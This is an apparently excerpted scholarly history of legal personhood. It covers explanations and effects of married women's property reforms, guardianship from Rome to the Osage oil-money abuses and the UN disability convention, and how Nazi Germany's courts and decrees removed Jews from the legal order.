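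The result depends both on mothers caring more than fathers about their children's welfare and on the marriage market. If fathers cared as much as mothers, wives' rights would not increase schooling, and θ would make no difference to the vote. If other families' choices did not affect a man's children, a high return to education would make him prefer patriarchy, because under wives' rights he would lose control over their schooling and gain too little in exchange.

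Slaveholders had no comparable motive. Most voters could expect their own daughters to become wives, but none expected their legitimate children to become slaves.

Doepke and Tertilt then look for these forces in the historical record. American women had almost seven children on average in 1800 and about 3.5 in 1900, while primary schooling became nearly universal. In England, fewer than 10% of children aged five to fourteen attended school in 1850, and about 70% did by 1900. The main reforms came while these trends were under way, as the model predicts.

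Doepke and Tertilt also find that supporters of reform increasingly based their arguments on the needs of children. A New York merchant told a Commons committee in 1868 that since his state's reform, women were sending their children "almost universally to school". In *The Times* of London, 23% of articles mentioning women's rights between 1840 and 1869 also mentioned education, compared with 41% between 1870 and 1899. They treat these counts cautiously, since many of the articles mentioned women's rights only in passing.

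This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Incomes, the size of cities and many other things changed in both countries at the same time. There is little direct evidence on the return to education, which the model depends on. American clerks earned 1.93 times as much as labourers in the 1830s and 2.50 times as much in 1895, but the economists who compiled these figures were unsure how the gap changed in between. Doepke and Tertilt reply that the cause of the growth in schooling does not matter, as long as educating children became a more important task for families. They also concede that people at the time often thought the new laws would affect only a few women with irresponsible husbands, whereas in the model the laws affect every marriage.

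### Rival explanations

Raquel Fernández also starts from men's conflicting interests as husbands and fathers, but she focuses on daughters' inheritance. Money that a father left to a married daughter went to his son-in-law. As families had fewer children, each daughter stood to inherit more, so fathers lost more under the old rule. In her model, extra wealth does not always favour reform, but continued growth eventually brings it about.

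Rick Geddes and Dean Lueck stress the gains from letting women own themselves and what they produce. A wife who does not own her wages has little reason to work hard for them. Once women could earn more in the market, the household lost more from this weak incentive, and husbands gained by giving up some control.

The earliest statutes may have been passed to protect family property from creditors. If a husband's business failed, property in his wife's name stayed in the family, so he benefited too. Hazan and colleagues do not count these "debt statutes" when dating women's rights. They follow the legal historian Richard Chused, who concluded that the early acts "made only modest adjustments in coverture law" because they protected wives from their husbands' creditors but not from their husbands.

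Historians have paid more attention to women's own campaigns. Ernestine Rose and Susan B. Anthony travelled through New York to demand control of wages, and Anthony concluded that a woman "must have a purse of her own". Hayward traces the campaign for the English act of 1882 back to Barbara Leigh Smith Bodichon and the Langham Place Group, a circle of reformers. Campaigners without votes still had to persuade men, so this explanation is compatible with any of the others.

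| Explanation | Where reform should come first | What the law should change |
|---|---|---|
| Children's schooling | Where schooling is growing and families are shrinking | The balance of power in marriage |
| Daughters' inheritance | Where fathers have few children | Control of inherited property |
| Wives' work | Where more wives could earn wages | Ownership of earnings |
| Creditors | Where many husbands are in debt | Liability for the husband's debts, with little new control for the wife |
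| Women's campaigns | Where women are well organised | Whatever the campaigners demanded |

Mississippi's act of 1839 closely matches the prediction about creditors, since it kept the husband's creditors from taking his wife's property but left him in charge of it. New York's act of 1860 does not match, because it gave wives rights against their husbands. So the first wave of statutes and the later ones probably had different causes.

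Geddes and Lueck found that the first states to grant both property and earnings rights were wealthier and more urban, and had more schooling for girls. Those facts fit several of the explanations. Doepke and Tertilt think other evidence counts against the explanation based on wives' work. Fewer than 5% of married women in the United States had jobs in 1890. Evan Roberts found that women's participation in the labour force was higher in states without the new laws, and that the laws did not change participation. New York's treatment of egg money also suggests that legislators were not mainly trying to encourage wives to work.

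Fernández found that states where women had fewer children tended to grant rights earlier. When she took this into account, household wealth no longer had a significant effect. This supports explanations based on the family over those based on jobs, but it does not distinguish the schooling explanation from the inheritance one, because both predict earlier reform where families are small.

Arenas-Arroyo and Wurm (2025), in *Empowered Mothers, Empowered Generations*, tried to predict the year of each state's property act from its characteristics in 1860, including marriage, fertility and women's work. None had a statistically significant effect. With only a few dozen states, such a test could easily miss a real relationship, but the result should lower confidence in any single explanation.

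The dates of the reforms are also uncertain. Arenas-Arroyo and Wurm date Mississippi's property act to 1880 because they exclude the early debt statutes, while Doepke and Tertilt name Maine, in 1844, as the first state to let wives own separate property. Creditors look important if Mississippi is counted as the first state to reform, in 1839. Using the 1880 date instead puts New York and Pennsylvania first, in 1848, which fits the accounts based on schooling and urban growth much better.

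Men's attitudes may have changed for reasons that had little to do with economics. Doepke, Tertilt and Voena (2012), in *The Economics and Politics of Women's Rights*, accept that culture may have played some independent part, but suspect that new technology changed both the attitudes and the laws.

### What the reforms changed

Hazan and colleagues used complete American census records from 1850 to 1920 to compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where one state had granted married women control of property and earnings before the other. Such counties probably had similar farms, towns and prices, so a gap that opened after the reform is likely to reflect the law. Births fell by about 3% when the law changed and by up to 7% three decades later. Children became 6 to 7% more likely to attend school. The researchers estimate that the reforms account for about 15% of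 the fall in fertility over the period and about 20% of the rise in schooling.

The second comparison relies on the fact that the laws were not retroactive, so a husband kept whatever he had already acquired from his wife. Within the same county, women who married after the reform ended up with about 0.2 fewer children than those who married before it. Couples who married at different times may also differ in other ways, but the two methods have different weaknesses and give similar results.

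Hazan and colleagues think wives wanted fewer children than their husbands because childbirth was dangerous. In 1900, about one birth in 125 killed the mother. In the states where this risk was highest, fertility fell more than twice as much after the reforms as it did elsewhere. They regard this as a problem for Doepke and Tertilt's model, in which mothers prefer fewer children only because they care more about each child's welfare.

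The objection only partly succeeds. If wives' rights increased schooling, for whatever reason, a father could still have wanted those rights for the families his children would marry into. The border comparison provides evidence Doepke and Tertilt lacked that the laws did increase schooling. It does not show that men voted for the laws because they expected this effect.

Arenas-Arroyo and Wurm used censuses from 1860 to 1910 to compare white, US-born Americans aged 20 to 40 who were born before and after their state's property act. Those born after the act were 4.2 percentage points less likely to be married. Women born after it were 4.5 points more likely to be in the labour force, an increase of about 30%, while men's participation did not change. Marriage and work had changed little for women who were already adults when the acts passed, so the effects may have taken a generation to appear.

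The study observes nobody over 40, so it cannot show whether people avoided marriage or only married later. Five states serve only as a comparison because, by the study's dating, nobody in the sample there came under a property act. All five are in the South, which differed from the rest of the country in many other ways. Acts that covered only earnings had no clear effect on the next generation.

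The studies also disagree about child survival and schooling. Arenas-Arroyo and Wurm find that property acts reduced child mortality, while Hazan and colleagues find no change in the proportion of children who survived. Hazan and colleagues find equal gains in schooling for boys and girls, but earlier work by Geddes and others found larger gains for girls.

Arenas-Arroyo and Wurm found no effect of the property acts on Black Americans. Slavery had lasted until 1865, and few Black families afterwards owned much that such an act could protect.

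## Guardianship and wardship: exclusion justified as protection

A ward keeps her property and most of her rights, but someone else has the power to use them. If a guardian rather than a husband had sold the seamstress's cows, the money would still have been hers.

Few people object to a guardian controlling a small child's property, but legislators and judges have imposed the same arrangement on adults who could manage their own affairs, and have also justified it as protection. Whether a guardianship protects the ward depends mostly on whether she can leave it, whether someone independent checks the guardian, and whether he can profit from what he controls.

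### Women, children and the insane in Rome

Roman children whose father had died had a guardian until the age of twelve for girls and fourteen for boys. Justinian's *Institutes* (translated by Moyle, 1913) required the guardian to give security for the child's property, unless the father had chosen him by will or a magistrate had first looked into his character. He also had to account for his management when the child came of age. Anyone, even the child's mother, sister or nurse, could ask a magistrate to remove a guardian they suspected of dishonesty. This mattered because the child could not make the complaint.

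Spendthrifts and people judged insane had a similar manager, called a curator. A madman could still make a valid will in a lucid interval, so his incapacity depended on his state of mind at the time.

Adult Roman women under neither a father's nor a husband's power also had a guardian, whatever their age. They ran their own affairs but needed his consent for certain acts, such as making a will. Gaius, in the *Institutes*, reported the traditional reason, that women were light-minded and easily deceived, and thought it more plausible than true. In most cases, he said, consent was a formality, and a magistrate would often force the guardian to give it. A freeborn woman could escape guardianship by having three children. Antti Arjava's *The End of Tutela Mulierum* uses legal texts and papyri to date the abolition of this guardianship to the reign of Constantine, in the early fourth century.

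Some guardians kept real power over a woman, notably a man who had freed her from slavery. He could normally refuse to consent to her will, and he stood to inherit if she died without one. Gaius admitted that this rule existed for the guardian's benefit.

The guardians of Roman children had a similar conflict of interest. If the father had named nobody, the guardian was the nearest male relative on the father's side, who was usually also next in line to inherit from the child. Justinian's lawyers thought this fair, because whoever stood to inherit should carry the burden of guardianship. Blackstone pointed out that English common law had the opposite rule for many children who inherited land. Their guardian was the nearest relative who could not inherit from them, because an heir would gain from the child's death.

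### Whole peoples as wards

American judges extended the idea of wardship from individuals to entire nations. In 1831 the Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from abolishing their government and seizing land that federal treaties had guaranteed to them. They could bring the case directly to that court only as a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that they were a distinct political society, capable of governing itself. But he called the tribes "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian", and held that they could not sue.

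When a child cannot sue, the guardian normally sues in the child's name. The federal government, as guardian of the Cherokee, did not sue for them because President Andrew Jackson sided with Georgia. No court had examined any Cherokee and found him incapable, and the government did not have to account to anyone for its conduct as guardian. Marshall said his court could not redress any wrongs the Cherokee might have suffered.

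In 1879 a federal court heard a complaint from Standing Bear, a chief of the Ponca, a Native American tribe. A treaty had reserved land for the Ponca near the Niobrara River, but in 1868 the government signed the same land away to the Sioux without consulting the Ponca. The tribe later moved to the Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma. Standing Bear testified that 158 of the 581 who went there died within a year or so. He left for home with a small group, carrying the bones of his son. General George Crook, under orders to send them back, arrested them on the Omaha reservation, and they applied for habeas corpus.

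The government's lawyer argued that only citizens could use the writ of habeas corpus. In *United States ex rel. Standing Bear v. Crook*, Judge Elmer Dundy replied that the statute used the words "persons" and "parties" and never mentioned citizens. He found Webster's definition of "person" "comprehensive enough, it would seem, to include even an Indian", and noted that federal statutes counted companies as persons. He added that Indians had to obey the criminal law like everyone else and so should be able to challenge an illegal imprisonment. Hargrave had made nearly the same argument for Somerset, and Taney had rejected its logic when he sent Amy to prison.

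Dundy found no statute or treaty that allowed the army to move peaceful people by force, and he released the group. If the army could take them to the Indian Territory, he wrote, it could also lock them in a penitentiary. His ruling was the first by a federal court that an Indian was a person under the laws of the United States, according to *Chief Standing Bear and the Declaration of Independence* (Bristow, 2025).

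The ruling recognised one right of legal persons, to challenge unlawful detention in court. John Elk, who had left his tribe and settled in Omaha, sought a further right, the vote. The registrar, Charles Wilkins, refused to register him in 1880. Elk argued that he was a citizen under the Fourteenth Amendment, which gives citizenship to people born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof".

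In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Elk owed allegiance to his tribe at birth and could not become a citizen without the government's consent. The majority said that "the nation whose wards they are" should decide whether Indians could leave their "state of pupilage". It read *Standing Bear* as establishing only that anyone, citizen or not, can challenge an unlawful detention, and noted that Dundy himself had joined the lower court's decision against Elk.

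A child leaves guardianship by growing up, but Elk could not leave it by any act of his own. Some statutes provided a way out. An 1870 act let the Winnebago in Minnesota become citizens if they proved to a court that they were intelligent and prudent enough to run their affairs, had adopted "the habits of civilized life" and had supported their families for five years. White voters faced no such test, though many would have found it difficult. Dissenting in Elk's case, Justice John Marshall Harlan said that the country still had a "despised and rejected class of persons with no nationality whatever", as quoted by the National Constitution Center.

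Two years later, in *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court treated wardship as a source of federal power. Congress had made it a federal crime for one Indian to murder another on a reservation, and two men charged with a killing at Hoopa Valley in California challenged the statute. Justice Samuel Miller found no authority for it in the Constitution's clause on commerce with the tribes. He relied mainly on the tribes' weakness, which he said was largely due to the federal government's own dealings with them. From that weakness, he wrote, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power."

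A court would normally remove a guardian who had ruined his ward, but Miller reasoned that the government had more authority over the tribes because it had left them dependent. His better argument was that the tribes needed protection from the people of the states around them, who were "often their deadliest enemies". Georgia's treatment of the Cherokee supported this argument. Yet in Oklahoma in the 1920s, Congress had left much of this protection to state courts.

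### The Osage oil money

The Osage reservation in Oklahoma lay over a large oilfield. When Congress divided the land among the tribe's members in 1906, it kept the minerals in common ownership and gave each of the 2,229 members an equal share of the income, called a headright. According to Famous Trials, a website on legal history, the yearly payment per person rose from $221 in 1915 to $12,400 in 1923.

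An act of 1912, reproduced in Rarick's *Lands Allotted Among the Osage Indians* (1978), gave Oklahoma's county courts authority over the estates of Osage orphans and of adults whom the courts found incompetent under state law. The journalist Vincent Schilling writes that from 1921 Osages had to prove their competence with money or have a financial guardian. According to the website Osage Culture, the courts chose these guardians from local white lawyers and businessmen.

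Congress had also forbidden the Secretary of the Interior to pay restricted members more than $1,000 a quarter, about a third of the quarterly income from one headright in 1923. An Oklahoma court held in *Wright v. Lamb* (1924) that this limit bound only the Secretary. Once money reached a guardian, only state law and the county court restricted how he spent it.

The Indian Rights Association's *Oklahoma's poor rich Indians* (1924) gives a first-hand account of a hearing in Osage County in November 1923 about Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. Her guardian, L. T. Hill, kept a store and made her shop there. She said he sold her worn blankets with holes in them at full price. He also charged her estate $2,750 for eight months of petrol, which his father-in-law sold. Judge Sturgill, who had appointed Hill, approved the bill.

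When Roberts moved to another county to live with her parents, Hill had her car and furniture seized. He also put a notice in the newspaper warning people not to give her credit. Her baby fell ill, and a doctor who heard about the notice left the case. Hill refused to send money, and the baby died.

By the time of the hearing, Sturgill had resigned as judge and was representing Hill before his own successor. He told the court that Roberts did not understand the value of money and was insane. The judge sustained most of his objections to her lawyer's evidence and dismissed the case within half an hour. The author later spent hours with Roberts and found her perfectly sane. She and her colleagues were campaigning for federal action and gave Hill's side little space. Even on a cautious reading, though, his position is damning, because he supplied his own ward at her expense and his lawyer had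 been the judge of his accounts.

Nobody knows how much the guardians took. Schilling credits the association with an estimate of at least $8 million. The figure needs caution because the association's report, as its subtitle shows, mainly concerned the Five Civilized Tribes, which do not include the Osage. In 1924 the Interior Department charged two dozen Osage County guardians with corruption, and all the cases were settled. A reporter for a BNN Bloomberg podcast found that the official records of one family's guardianships are still sealed in the county courthouse. She learned about the guardianships largely because one ward, Myron Bangs Jr., had paid for a private audit and sent the results to the government, which sued his guardians in 1941.

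Most wards could not do that, but they had an official protector. Under the 1912 act the courts had to send the federal superintendent of the Osage Agency a copy of every paper in a guardianship. Oklahoma's appeal judges enforced this rule in *In re Pitts' Guardianship* (1925), where a trust company, as guardian of two orphans, wanted to hire lawyers to get the children's money from the Secretary. The judges held that the county court had no jurisdiction until the superintendent received the file. The superintendent could also appear in court, investigate and prosecute, but if he found that a guardian was wasting an estate, he had to report it to the same county court that had appointed the guardian.

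The House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924) records a month of hearings prompted by the association's report. Early the next year Congress required the Secretary's approval for new guardians of most restricted Osages. By then, outsiders had murdered a number of Osages for their headrights, so the same act barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting from the victim. It also stopped most non-Indians from inheriting restricted property from Osages of half or more Indian blood. Congress was removing the motive for murder, as Parliament had done when it stopped insurance payments for drowned slaves.

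Osages could leave the system by obtaining a certificate of competency from the Secretary. From 1925 he could revoke it if he decided that the holder was squandering money, and no court could review his decision. In 1929 Congress used ancestry as a test of competence, ordering him to issue certificates within ten years to all members with land allotments and less than half Osage blood.

Leaving guardianship could also be dangerous. In 1922, according to federal charges against a Tulsa lawyer, employees of an oil company took eighteen-year-old Millie Naharkey out of Oklahoma as she was about to come of age. The charges alleged that they plied her with drink and had her sign away land worth $150,000 for $1,000 in cash. Defenders of guardianship could fairly cite her case, because she was robbed as soon as her signature became valid. But the government could pursue the lawyer who obtained the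 deed without taking away her right to sign one.

Of the three conditions, the guardian's chance to profit seems to explain most of what went wrong in Osage County. The wards had a possible way out of guardianship and a federal reviewer, but neither was enough to stop guardians who profited from every purchase. A ban on guardians trading with their wards would have been easier to enforce than a rule that each blanket be worth its price. It would not have removed every conflict of interest, since guardians need some payment and unpaid relatives may hope to inherit, but an outsider could have set a fixed fee.

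### Whether adults should have guardians at all

Courts in most countries can still appoint a guardian for an adult with dementia, an intellectual disability or a severe mental illness. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to recognize that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to provide the support disabled people need to use it.

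In 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, said that an impairment must never be a ground for denying legal capacity. It called for an end to "substitute decision-making". The corrected version of its *General comment No. 1* defines this by any one of three features: the state removes someone's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will; or the decision-maker follows the person's supposed best interests instead of their will and preferences.

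The committee wants to replace guardianship with supported decision-making. If a woman with Down's syndrome wants to rent a flat, a guardian can refuse on her behalf. A supporter explains the lease to her, including what happens if she misses a payment, but she decides, and her signature binds her and the landlord. The main argument for this is that other adults can usually make foolish decisions without losing the right to decide, while a disabled person's first bad investment can become evidence of incapacity.

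The hardest cases for the committee involve people who cannot form or express a decision even with help. For someone in a coma, the committee says supporters should follow the best interpretation of what the person would want. Critics reply that someone else is still deciding. This dispute is partly about words, but it matters whether a doctor asks what the patient would have chosen or what is good for her.

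If a stranger persuades a woman with dementia to give him her house, a court can cancel the gift for undue influence, as it could for anyone. But if she stops paying for heating because she believes it is summer, nobody has manipulated her, and a supporter who may only advise her cannot keep the house warm. Someone needs the power to pay the bill against her stated wishes, at least for a while. The committee's position seems too absolute here, though a power to pay one bill is much narrower than control over everything she owns.

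When Australia and Canada joined the convention, they declared their understanding that it let them keep substitute decision-making with safeguards. The convention requires measures concerning legal capacity to be free of conflicts of interest, to last as short a time as possible and to undergo regular independent review. The committee reads these requirements as safeguards for support in making decisions, while governments have read them as conditions for a limited guardianship.

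A 2021 German reform requires guardians to follow the ward's wishes in most matters. In 2023 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objected that the law did not eliminate all forms of substitute decision-making and that Germany had no national strategy for introducing supported decision-making.

Governments that keep guardianship for severe cases need a way to stop it from spreading to milder ones. Finland has also reformed its guardianship law, but according to a later collection by the International Disability Alliance (2025), the committee still found many disabled people under guardianship there and too little effort to replace it with support.

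## How Nazi Germany removed Jews from its legal order

Most of the groups described so far had never held full legal personhood, or had lost it through a private event such as a wedding. German Jews, by contrast, had had the same legal rights as other Germans since 1871. About half a million Jews lived in Germany when Hitler took office in January 1933. Within ten years the government had taken away their rights to hold office, trade, own property and go to court. Throughout that time the country's judges, who had a reputation for applying detailed codes exactly, went on enforcing leases, debts and patents for most other Germans.

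### Two systems of government at once

Ernst Fraenkel, a labour lawyer in Berlin, saw this happen in the courts. He was Jewish, but the government let him keep practising after 1933 because he had fought in the First World War. He wrote his analysis in secret, and an official at the French embassy took the first draft to Paris in his diplomatic luggage. Fraenkel fled in 1938.

In *The Dual State*, Fraenkel (1941) argued that Germany had two systems of government at once. In what he called the normative state, courts and agencies applied statutes and earlier decisions. In the prerogative state, the Gestapo (the secret police) and other political bodies acted as they liked and answered to no court. Both the government and the Nazi party had officials in each system.

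The prerogative state rested on one emergency decree. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire gutted the parliament building, the government suspended basic rights, including the constitutional protection of property, until further notice and never restored them. In 1934 the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil and criminal court, still stressed that the suspension was temporary. A year later a Prussian court held that the decree freed the police from all legal restraints in pursuing the decree's aims, and that nobody could appeal on the ground that a police measure was unnecessary.

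The offices that controlled foreign exchange had wide discretion but were not part of the prerogative state, because a court could annul decisions they made outside their field. The Gestapo's field had no limits, because the political authorities could call any matter political. Ordinary law applied only until those authorities chose to take over a case, and the choice was theirs alone. A Saxon court explained in 1938 that officials could refuse a building permit under the emergency decree without giving reasons, but that the usual building law and procedure applied if they did not invoke the decree.

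Fraenkel came to this view through a lawsuit he won over the wages of an association's dismissed employees. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, the Gestapo responded by seizing the association's assets, including the money owed to his clients, and paying it into the Prussian treasury. He later compared his work to that of a railway switchman, because he tried to keep his clients' cases in the normative state. Some of his colleagues worked to have their clients punished by a court, because the clients would otherwise be punished outside the courts.

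He relied mainly on published decisions of civil, administrative and labour courts. Censors kept most political trials out of print, so he could say less about those. But law journals regularly printed ordinary judgments that loyal Nazis then attacked, which suggests that the published record was not mere propaganda.

Many of these judgments upheld property and contract rights against Nazi slogans. A shepherd who wanted to graze his flock in another man's woods quoted the party's motto that the common good comes before private gain, but the Prussian court upheld the owner's rights under the civil code. A Bavarian town argued that the changed political situation allowed it to cancel an 1882 agreement to help pay its Catholic priest, and lost. A debtor in Hamburg refused to pay mortgage interest because the party programme promised to abolish "interest-slavery". The court told him to leave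 that to Hitler and ordered him to pay.

The same legal system gave no such protection in political cases. Bavaria's highest court convicted a man a second time for distributing illegal leaflets, although it acknowledged that the law forbade a second trial. A Saxon court denied a midwife her permit because she was suspected of belonging to the Jehovah's Witnesses, while accepting that she had done nothing against the state.

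Fraenkel thought the normative state survived because a capitalist economy needs predictable law. Werner Best, the Gestapo's legal counsel, similarly wrote that the state should bind itself by rules where the "constructive forces of the nation" needed to foresee what it would do. Business leaders generally counted among those forces, but Jews did not.

### From public office to property

On 7 April 1933, the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service forced officials of "non-Aryan" descent to retire, and a second law barred many Jewish lawyers from practising. Both laws exempted people who had been in their profession since August 1914 or had fought at the front in the First World War. Jews could still own property, make contracts and sue.

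One of the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 reserved full political rights for citizens of German or related blood, and another banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and non-Jewish Germans. A decree that November classed anyone with three or more Jewish grandparents as a Jew, along with some people who had two. Officials determined the grandparents' supposed race by their religion, using records of synagogue membership.

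In April 1938 the government required Jews to register assets worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks and to get permission before selling a business. It also empowered Hermann Göring, who was preparing the economy for war, to make the registered assets serve that economy. Owners kept legal title to their property but lost what Hohfeld called an immunity, since officials could now change their rights over it without their consent.

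On 9 and 10 November 1938 Nazi mobs burned synagogues and wrecked thousands of Jewish shops. The government fined the Jewish population a billion Reichsmarks, made the shopkeepers repair the damage and confiscated their insurance claims. A decree of 12 November barred Jews from running shops and workshops, or managing firms, from the start of 1939. A December decree let officials order Jewish owners to sell firms or land, and appoint trustees to sell them if the owners did not.

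A decree of 25 November 1941 took German nationality from Jews living abroad, which left most of them stateless, and transferred their property to the Reich. Deportation counted as moving abroad, so a deported family's property passed to the state when its train crossed the border, without any judgment against the family. Auschwitz lay in territory that Germany had annexed, so finance offices had to use separate confiscation orders for people sent there, and they kept to this distinction even while Germans were murdering the deportees.

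In July 1943 the government removed Jews from the criminal courts and left their punishment to the police, without even a trial like the one the slave Amy had received.

The decrees of 1938 came late in the process. Historians estimate that Jews owned about 100,000 businesses in 1933 and only about 40,000 by April 1938. Boycotts, threats and lost contracts had closed the others or forced their owners to sell while Jews still had the legal right to trade. In one case Fraenkel describes, a Jew and a non-Jew jointly owned a tobacco shop for sailors in the port of Hamburg. The party's district leader threatened to take away the shop's licence, in breach of two orders from the Ministry of Economics. The court recognised that the threat was unlawful but dissolved the partnership anyway, reasoning that the non-Jewish partner could not be expected to resist the party.

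### What judges did without being told

At first some judges protected Jewish traders. When a Cologne court declared Jewish merchants unreliable as a group, Prussia's highest administrative court overruled it in 1935. The Reichsgericht ruled against an insurance agent who had circulated a list of a competitor's directors with Jewish-sounding names. Fraenkel thought such judges mainly wanted to prevent economic disruption, and that they stopped protecting Jews once Jews no longer mattered to the economy.

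Other judges gave way sooner. In a test case brought by fifty Jews, a Berlin labor court let Nazi-controlled firms dismiss Jews without notice, according to *Berlin Labor Court Upholds Expulsion of Jewish Workers*, a report by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news service. JTA's *Jewish Cattle Dealers Lose Suit Against Reich Cooperative* reported that judges in Aachen rejected a claim because they held that the law's meaning under Nazi racial principles mattered, not its "dead letter".

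The best-known ruling concerned the film director Erik Charell. In February 1933 the film company Ufa bought the rights to one of his scripts from an agency for 130,000 Reichsmarks and paid 26,000 in advance. Ufa could withdraw if Charell was unable to direct the film because of "illness, death or similar reason". Soon after the Nazis took power, Ufa's board resolved to cancel his contract. The board also asked for consideration in cases of hardship, according to its minutes, published as *On the Continued Employment of Jewish Staff Members and Employees*. Ufa withdrew on 5 April, two days before the civil service law, which did not apply to film directors.

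The Reichsgericht let Ufa recover its money in June 1936. Krach (2005), in *Herzfelder ./. Schweitzer Verlag, OLG München 5 U 791/37*, explains that the judges were interpreting one clause of one contract. They held that a change in a person's legal standing on racial grounds recognised by law was equivalent to illness or death if it equally prevented him from doing the work. Later writers often say, less exactly, that the court declared Jews civilly dead, meaning that they had lost their legal personality while still alive. But the judges also wrote that in the Nazi view only people of German descent had full legal standing, though no statute said so. The court had in effect decided that Jews were already less than full legal persons in 1933, two years before the Nuremberg Laws.

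The same comparison with death once helped a Jewish claimant. Felix Herzfelder, a Munich lawyer, had written the section on inheritance in a standard commentary on the civil code since its first edition. He signed the contract for the tenth edition in February 1933, and that December his publisher told him that his work was no longer possible. If illness or death stopped him, the contract entitled him or his heirs to at least half the previous fee. In 1934 and 1935 two Munich courts released the publisher from the contract, but treated Herzfelder as a man too ill to work and awarded him 7,000 Reichsmarks, payable as the new edition appeared.

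When the first part came out in 1937, the publisher refused to pay Herzfelder. Its lawyer gave the court newspaper articles that called him a Shylock and warned the judges against wrong decisions. The presiding judge, Hans Ehard, asked the lawyer whether he meant that Herzfelder must lose because he was a Jew. The court held that the Nuremberg Laws did not release Germans from contracts with Jews. It then cited the Charell ruling to treat Herzfelder's exclusion as equivalent to his death, so that he could collect what his heirs would have received. Ehard suffered no consequences. Krach found records of further payments in 1942 and 1944, but it is doubtful whether Herzfelder ever received them. He had fled to Palestine, and the Reich had by then confiscated the property of Jews abroad.

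The legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch argued in 1946 that German judges had been defenceless against unjust statutes because their training taught them to apply any statute. The decisions about Jews do not fit this well. The Nuremberg Laws did bind judges, but some judges read them as broadly as they could. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's page *Supreme Court Decision on the Nuremberg Race Laws* describes how a Reichsgericht ruling of December 1936 made the laws easier to enforce. The judges in Aachen and in the Charell case went beyond any statute, while Ehard's court protected a Jew by reading a contract and a law closely. In the first years, a strict formalist would have done less harm than a judge who looked for the spirit of the new order. This defence of formalism is weaker after 1938, when the statutes themselves took away the rights Jews had left.

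### Whether other owners took fright

According to the precedent argument, property holders will defend a weak group because each fears being next. Non-Jewish German owners had some reason to be afraid. JTA's *Reich Supreme Court Cancels Jews Lease in Interests of People* reported that the Reichsgericht had cancelled a cinema owner's lease of city land in Berlin. The court ruled that contracts lapse if carrying them out is not in the interest of the German people, and this rule was not limited to Jewish tenants. The government also took property from non-Jews. It confiscated the assets of the trade unions in 1933, forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers to give up his companies, and seized the fortune of the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen after he fled in 1939.

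Yet by 1938 German industry was investing more than it had in 1928, before the Depression. The economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argued in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006) that companies could usually refuse a project the government wanted, and that officials had to win them over with subsidies or guaranteed sales. In their account, managers worried about being left with useless factories once rearmament ended. Managers would hardly have bargained over the return on a plant twenty years ahead if they had expected confiscation.

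Investment is an imperfect measure of owners' confidence, because military orders made it profitable and exchange controls kept money in the country. From the end of 1936 Germans could face the death penalty for moving wealth abroad, so frightened owners had few places to take their capital. They might also have obeyed out of fear. Other industrialists stayed quiet, and Thyssen's fate gave them a reason to.

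Still, the evidence suggests that what happened to Jews did little to make other owners fear for their own property. The legal definition of a Jew by grandparents probably helped reassure them. A manufacturer with four Protestant grandparents could prove from church registers that the definition did not cover him, and the government could not easily change it to include him. Junkers and Thyssen had crossed the government in some way, which another owner could hope to avoid. The courts also reassured him each time they upheld an ordinary contract. A vaguer test, such as the loyalty test the Gestapo used in political matters, would have frightened more people.

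Private buyers could also gain from the transfer of Jewish businesses to non-Jews, which the Nazis called "Aryanisation". The buyers included competitors, employees, banks and large industrialists. Josef Neckermann acquired Karl Joel's mail-order business in Berlin in 1938 for much less than it was worth, and Joel fled to Switzerland without receiving the price. Friedrich Flick's steel group obtained coal mines from the Petschek family. Sellers often had to accept payment into blocked accounts, and emigration taxes and the fine of 1938 took much of what remained. The state and the buyers therefore shared the profit, and both had a reason not to object.

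The German economy as a whole lost from the exclusion of Jews. Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (2021), compared share prices before and after 1933 for companies on the Berlin stock exchange that had senior managers of Jewish origin in 1932 and companies that had none. The prices of the affected companies fell by about 10% on average relative to the others, and had not recovered by 1943, when the data end. Their dividends and return on assets fell too. The researchers estimated the total loss in market value at about 1.8% of Germany's annual national product.

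These companies may also have lost customers to boycotts or been refused government contracts, which would exaggerate the effect of losing managers. But the losses were greater where the expelled managers had university degrees or links to many other firms. A boycott would not depend on a director's education, so this supports the researchers' view that losing managers hurt the companies. Most of the shareholders who lost money were not Jewish. Each lost a little, whereas someone who bought a competitor's shop for half its value gained a great deal.

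### Disputes over the dual state

Fraenkel's description of the courts has held up better than his explanation of their behaviour. Morris (2020), in *Legal Sabotage*, calls his analysis of the two states pioneering but finds his argument that Nazism served late monopoly capitalism dated. The persecution of Jews is hard to explain as a service to business because it lowered the value of large companies. The need for predictable law better explains why the courts kept protecting the contracts of non-Jews.

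A second criticism is that the boundary between the two states kept shifting. *Fraenkel's Dual State*, an article on labour law under the dictatorship, makes this argument and adds that officials came to direct the courts instead of being checked by them. Private law also changed from within. *Gelenkte Justiz* (1963) reproduces a wartime text declaring a German's bequest to a Jew void because it offended good morals, under a general clause of the civil code much older than Hitler's government. The Gestapo did not need to intervene in such a case. The criticism extends Fraenkel's account more than it refutes it, since he had seen courts capitulate by 1937, but it means that the normative state did not protect Jews from racial policy.

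Meierhenrich (2018), in *The remnants of the Rechtsstaat*, wants to revive the concept and use it to build a theory of an "authoritarian rule of law" that also covers other dictatorships. Whether the phrase suits Nazi Germany depends on how much predictability the rule of law requires. German courts applied general rules to most commercial disputes, as the rule of law in the narrow sense requires. But the political authorities could remove any case from the courts, so even a non-Jewish creditor could rely on the law only as long as they did not intervene. For this reason, Fraenkel did not think the normative state was a rule of law.

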